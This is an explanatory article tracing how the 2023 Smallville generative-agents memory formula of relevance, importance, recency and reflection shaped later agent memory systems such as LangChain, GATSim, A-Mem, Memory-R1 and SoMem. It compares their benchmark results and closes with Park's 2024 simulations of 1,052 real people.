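The retrieval formula spread first. LangChain, a company whose software library helps programmers build applications on language models, added a version of the formula to that library within weeks of the 2023 paper. Its developers thought the retrieval logic would be useful elsewhere, but left out the simulated town because they considered it too complex and specific. They also published a notebook that reproduces part of the original setup, including reflection.

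Unlike many later developers, LangChain named its source. Sheverev and colleagues report that Mem0, a popular memory tool, also ranks memories by relevance, importance and recency. They regard almost everything since 2023 as refining or replacing some component of Park's formula. The resemblance they describe doesn't show that each designer started from Park's paper.

### Three variants of the score

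LangChain's time-weighted retriever keeps similarity and recency but has no importance rating:

score = similarity + (1 − decay rate)^(hours since last access)

In LangChain, as in Smallville, retrieving a memory restarts its decay, so frequently used memories stay "fresh", the word used in LangChain's documentation. LangChain leaves out importance scores, which saves a model call for every new memory. A decay rate of 0.005 gives the same curve as Park's, but LangChain's formula doesn't rescale the scores. A memory loses about 0.21 points after two days without access, whereas Park's scaling can turn the same gap into a full point.

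Liu, Li and Ma (2025), in *GATSim*, adapted generative agents to simulate city traffic. They credit Park's work, and their sample agent is a barista named Isabella Rodriguez who "loves making people feel welcome". Their system can match a memory to a query by keywords, by embeddings, or by place and time. It then adds recency and importance to the weighted match. The place-and-time match is:

match = overlap of places × overlap of times

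overlap = items in both sets ÷ items in the smaller set

Suppose an agent plans to drive along Avenue 3 between 8:00 and 9:00 and remembers a traffic jam there from 7:00 to 9:00. The planned hour falls entirely within the remembered period, so both overlaps are 1 and the match is perfect. A memory of traffic on the same road at midnight scores 0. Embedding similarity might be almost the same for the two memories, because both are about traffic on Avenue 3.

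GATSim measures recency in days and recommends multiplying the recency score by 0.90 or 0.95 per day. Park's hourly factor of 0.995 is about 0.887 per day, so a factor of 0.90 gives nearly the same rate of decay. GATSim makes a larger change by having memories expire, the least important first.

Mesa-LLM's developers also credit Park, but they haven't yet implemented relevance. The system rates events from 1 to 5 by how useful they are for a task, rather than how poignant they are, and the rating prompt includes up to five earlier memories for context. Recency depends on when the agent formed a memory, so retrieving the memory doesn't raise its recency score. This avoids the feedback that can keep a memory near the top of Park's ranking. But without relevance, an agent retrieves the same memories whether somebody asks about groceries or the election.

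Sheverev and colleagues tested a change to relevance by adding BM25, a word-matching method, to several systems that searched by embeddings. They evaluated the systems with questions about 252 research papers. Adding BM25 improved scores more than any other change they measured, and three quite different systems finished within 0.03 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Research papers are full of distinctive model names, which are easy to find by word matching. The method might also help agents in a simulated town full of named people and places, though the study didn't test this.

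### Reflecting on people and on failures

Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in March 2023, has a similar name to Park's reflection but a different purpose. It appeared a few weeks before Park's paper, so the similarity isn't due to borrowing. According to Sheverev and colleagues, an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a critique of what went wrong. The next attempt's prompt includes this critique.

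After a program fails, a Reflexion agent could write a critique such as "check for an empty list next time", then test that advice by running the new program. A Smallville agent runs no comparable test on a reflection such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research". Reflexion also keeps only one to three critiques, because a longer list gives the agent contradictory advice, whereas Smallville's reflections accumulate.

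GATSim stays closer to Park's version. Its agents reflect while making decisions, at the end of each day and over longer periods. The long-term reflection carries unfinished tasks and commitments into later days, which might have helped the Smallville agents who were interested in Isabella's party but never scheduled it. GATSim's agents were still unreliable. Members of a household would agree on who should look after the children, then change their plans during the day without consulting each other. On its first day, one agent reflected that an avenue had been "consistently congested during the morning commute", although it had never travelled that way.

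### Agents that manage their own memory

In Smallville, Park's team decided in advance how the system would score memories and when it would reflect. Du (2026) calls this heuristic control in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Under prompted control, the model decides when to save or search for information, using commands that the developers provide, as in MemGPT, a 2023 system modelled on an operating system. Under learned control, training teaches the model which memory operations lead to better results.

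A-Mem (2025) gives the model more say over how memories are organised. Sheverev and colleagues describe its procedure, which borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked notes on cards:

1. The system stores a new memory as a note with its original content and a time stamp.
2. The model adds keywords, tags and a short description of the context.
3. The system links the note to the most similar existing notes.
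4. The model rewrites the descriptions and tags of those older notes in light of the new one.

A-Mem's last step could help with Isabella's empty refrigerator, which Smallville's fixed ratings would keep marking as unimportant. A note about catering for a party could link to the one about the refrigerator, and the model could add that she needs to restock first. The model could also add a mistaken connection, which would affect later searches.

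Memory-R1, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to manage memories. For each new piece of information, the model chooses whether to add a memory, update one, delete one or do nothing. If an agent has stored that a party starts at five and then hears that it has moved to six, adding a memory would leave two conflicting times, while updating the old one would leave only the correct time. The system later answers a question from the resulting memories, and a correct answer earns a reward. Over many questions, the model learns which choices tend to lead to correct answers.

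Sheverev and colleagues report that about 152 question-and-answer pairs were enough for Memory-R1 to beat strong earlier systems. They consider the approach very promising but say the best ready-to-use systems don't yet rely on it. The reward also shapes what the model learns to keep. Training a system to answer factual questions doesn't specifically reward it for preserving the small habits that make a character believable.

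Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, list automated memory design and closer integration with reinforcement learning among the research frontiers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, collected 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that research accelerated rapidly in 2025. They report that researchers increasingly train models to choose what stays in the context window instead of writing rules for it.

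Du's survey is less reliable on Smallville. It says the town's agents behaved coherently for months, but the town ran for only two days. It also says that agents without reflection became repetitive within 48 simulated hours, although Park's team removed reflection only for the interviews at the end.

### How well the newer systems work

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SoMem, in which an agent keeps its memory in ordinary linked documents. The original records never change. The agent writes topic documents that group and summarise the records, and can reorganise the topic documents as it learns more. Each statement links to the records behind it, much as a Smallville reflection points to its evidence. The software rejects edits that break these links, but it can't check whether a statement is true. To answer a question, the agent searches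 and reads the files in as many steps as it needs.

The researchers compared SoMem with six other memory systems and with a model that simply received the entire history. GPT-6 Luna wrote the memories and answered the questions in every case, and another model marked the answers. The three tests use long conversation histories:

| Method | LoCoMo (1,540 questions) | BEAM-100K (400) | LongMemEval-S (500) |
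|---|---|---|---|
| SoMem | 88.96% | 54.02% | 76.50% |
| Entire history | 84.22% | 50.92% | 65.80% |
| E-mem | 86.30% | 43.36% | 65.20% |
| Mem0 | 80.32% | 49.00% | 72.80% |
| LightMem | 77.99% | 43.54% | 74.50% |
| A-Mem | 60.06% | 50.51% | 62.80% |

SoMem came first on all three tests, by two to three points over the best alternative. This suggests that agents can organise their own memory well, but A-Mem also lets the model organise its notes, and it did worse on every test than giving the model the entire history. SoMem was weaker than Mem0 when a fact had changed during the LongMemEval conversations, answering 78% of those questions correctly compared with 91% for Mem0.

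The researchers also tested SoMem on LoCoMo with parts switched off, which comes closer than any of the other tests to isolating Park's ideas. SoMem normally starts each query with a list of the newest entries. Removing the list lowered accuracy from 88.96% to 87.66%, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent could still find those entries by searching, so this is a weak test of recency. Removing the topic documents lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and removing the original records lowered it by 8.6. Topic documents resemble reflections because a model derives them from records, but they also contain plain facts.

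Importance is harder to judge. SoMem has a short document of lasting preferences and frequently needed background. Accuracy was the same without it, but LoCoMo's questions rarely concern such things. Like Park's team, Fu and colleagues took the shortcut of building the memory with every part in place and only then restricting access to it.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems, including A-Mem and Mem0, on questions designed to expose particular faults, since overall accuracy doesn't show where a system went wrong. A judge model then examined what each system had stored and retrieved. In one case, the original text described a character named Thorne who builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system kept the automatons and a motivation chart but lost the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start building at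 5 out of 10, the model answered "Probably not" and suggested he might do a small related task.

Other questions required several connected memories. In one example, a woman calls her mother whenever she drinks her morning espresso, plans a day trip after the call, packs snacks when she plans a trip, and takes photographs when she packs snacks. The question is what she ends up doing when she drinks espresso. A search for espresso easily finds the first memory but may miss the last. Tom Moreno's confusion about Isabella's party was a similar retrieval failure.

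Garg and colleagues found that retrieving more memories or using a stronger model inside the memory system brought little improvement on most tasks. Stronger models sometimes wrote wordier memories that worsened results. SoMem's LongMemEval score rose to 90.2% when DeepSeek V4 Flash replaced GPT-6 Luna, but the new model both wrote the memories and answered the questions, so the gain may have come from the answering. When Fu and colleagues varied the writing and answering models separately on LoCoMo, DeepSeek answered about 93% of questions correctly with memories written by any of three models. The choice of model may therefore matter more for using memories than for writing them.

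Garg and colleagues also tried storing each conversation word for word and retrieving it by similarity alone, which is close to Smallville's memory stream with only the relevance score. This method often beat at least one of the four systems but almost never all of them. It did best when an exact condition mattered and worst when the answer depended on several scattered facts. These results and SoMem's support Park's decision to keep original observations alongside the conclusions drawn from them.

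Researchers now also study attacks that plant false memories in agents, a danger that Park and colleagues foresaw in 2023.

### Whether a longer context window is enough

Park's team worried that a character's full record would not fit in the model's context window, and that it would distract the model. Fitting the record in matters much less now, because the largest context windows would probably hold a Smallville character's two days, though not the record of a character that lives for years. Even when the record fits, using all of it is still expensive, because the system calls the model many times a day for each character and every call would have to include the whole record.

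The evidence that a long history distracts a model is mixed. Giving GPT-6 Luna the entire history beat five of SoMem's six rivals on LoCoMo and all six on BEAM-100K, so poor retrieval can do more harm than a long prompt. On LongMemEval, the model with the entire history answered 42% of questions about time correctly, against SoMem's 73%, but it beat SoMem on questions about facts that had changed, 92% to 78%. The model answered without extra reasoning in all these tests, and more reasoning might help it use a long history.

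The amount of retrieved text can also distort comparisons between memory systems. In another test by Sheverev and colleagues, on 81 papers about AI memory, a system called Graphiti won clearly, but only because it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When the researchers limited every system to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti scored 5.27 out of 10 and simple retrieval scored 7.25.

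### From invented characters to 1,052 real people

Park's next agents represented real people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) replaced Smallville's one-paragraph biographies with two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer asked about their life stories and views on controversial issues, and asked follow-up questions based on their answers.

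The team kept a natural-language memory and a form of reflection but dropped most of the components that simulated life in a town. A two-hour interview fits in a modern context window, so the system puts the whole transcript in the prompt and does not need to score passages by recency, importance and relevance. It also has no daily planning, because the agents answer surveys and take part in experiments instead of simulating a day's activities.

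Reflection also changed. A model reads the interview from the viewpoint of an expert in a field such as economics or psychology, instead of posing questions about an agent's recent memories. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park calls the result a "higher-level synthesis". A model reading as an economist might note that the interviewee avoids risks, even if they never said so.

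The researchers could now measure accuracy instead of believability. Participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. People don't always repeat their answers, so the team divided each agent's accuracy by the participant's consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 66%, the agent's score is about 83%.

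*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Park, Zou and colleagues, originally reported 85%, a figure Park still quoted in 2026. According to the paper's entry on the Human–AI Coevolution site, the revised version gives 83% for agents based on interviews, 82% for those based on survey answers and 86% for those based on both. Interviews therefore give only a one-point advantage over survey answers, although combining the two helps. In the original study, agents based only on a short paragraph the participant had written, the nearest equivalent to a Smallville biography, did worse than the interview agents.

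These scores are for individual answers, so they don't show whether a group of such agents would behave like a real community over days or weeks. The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, says current architectures "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

### Park's view in 2026

Park told Latent Space that prompting works when a model has already learned the "social physics" of a situation and only has to react to it. When the model hasn't learned this, he thinks developers have to train it. For that training, his company Simile uses interviews, records of behaviour such as purchases, and randomised experiments, which show how people's choices change when one condition changes.

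Park said that leading general models predict human behaviour with about 50 to 60% accuracy for the general population and sometimes only 20 to 30% for niche groups. He said customers get excited at 85%. Park sells a competing product, and he didn't describe the tests behind the accuracy figures. He also told Sequoia Capital that larger models have stopped getting better at simulating people, because their developers train them to be rational and people often aren't.

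Sequoia's interviewer asked whether errors build up when simulated people talk to each other. Park said it depends on the question being studied. Some outcomes recur even if individual agents are slightly wrong. For example, a social network nearly always develops a few members with far more connections than the rest. Other outcomes, such as the winner of an election, can depend on small events. For these, he would run the simulation perhaps 100 times and report how often each result occurs.

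Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, but they can't reveal an error that every run shares. Liu and colleagues note that choices such as how far an agent can see, or how finely it divides its day, affect how realistic GATSim's agents are. Memory design probably matters too, since what a system retrieves affects what an agent does next. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that language models have revived old doubts about whether such simulations are sufficiently grounded in evidence. A thorough test would therefore repeat the run, vary the memory system, and compare the results with what real people did.

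Attendance at Isabella's party seems sensitive to small events, because a single retrieved memory could determine whether a guest came.
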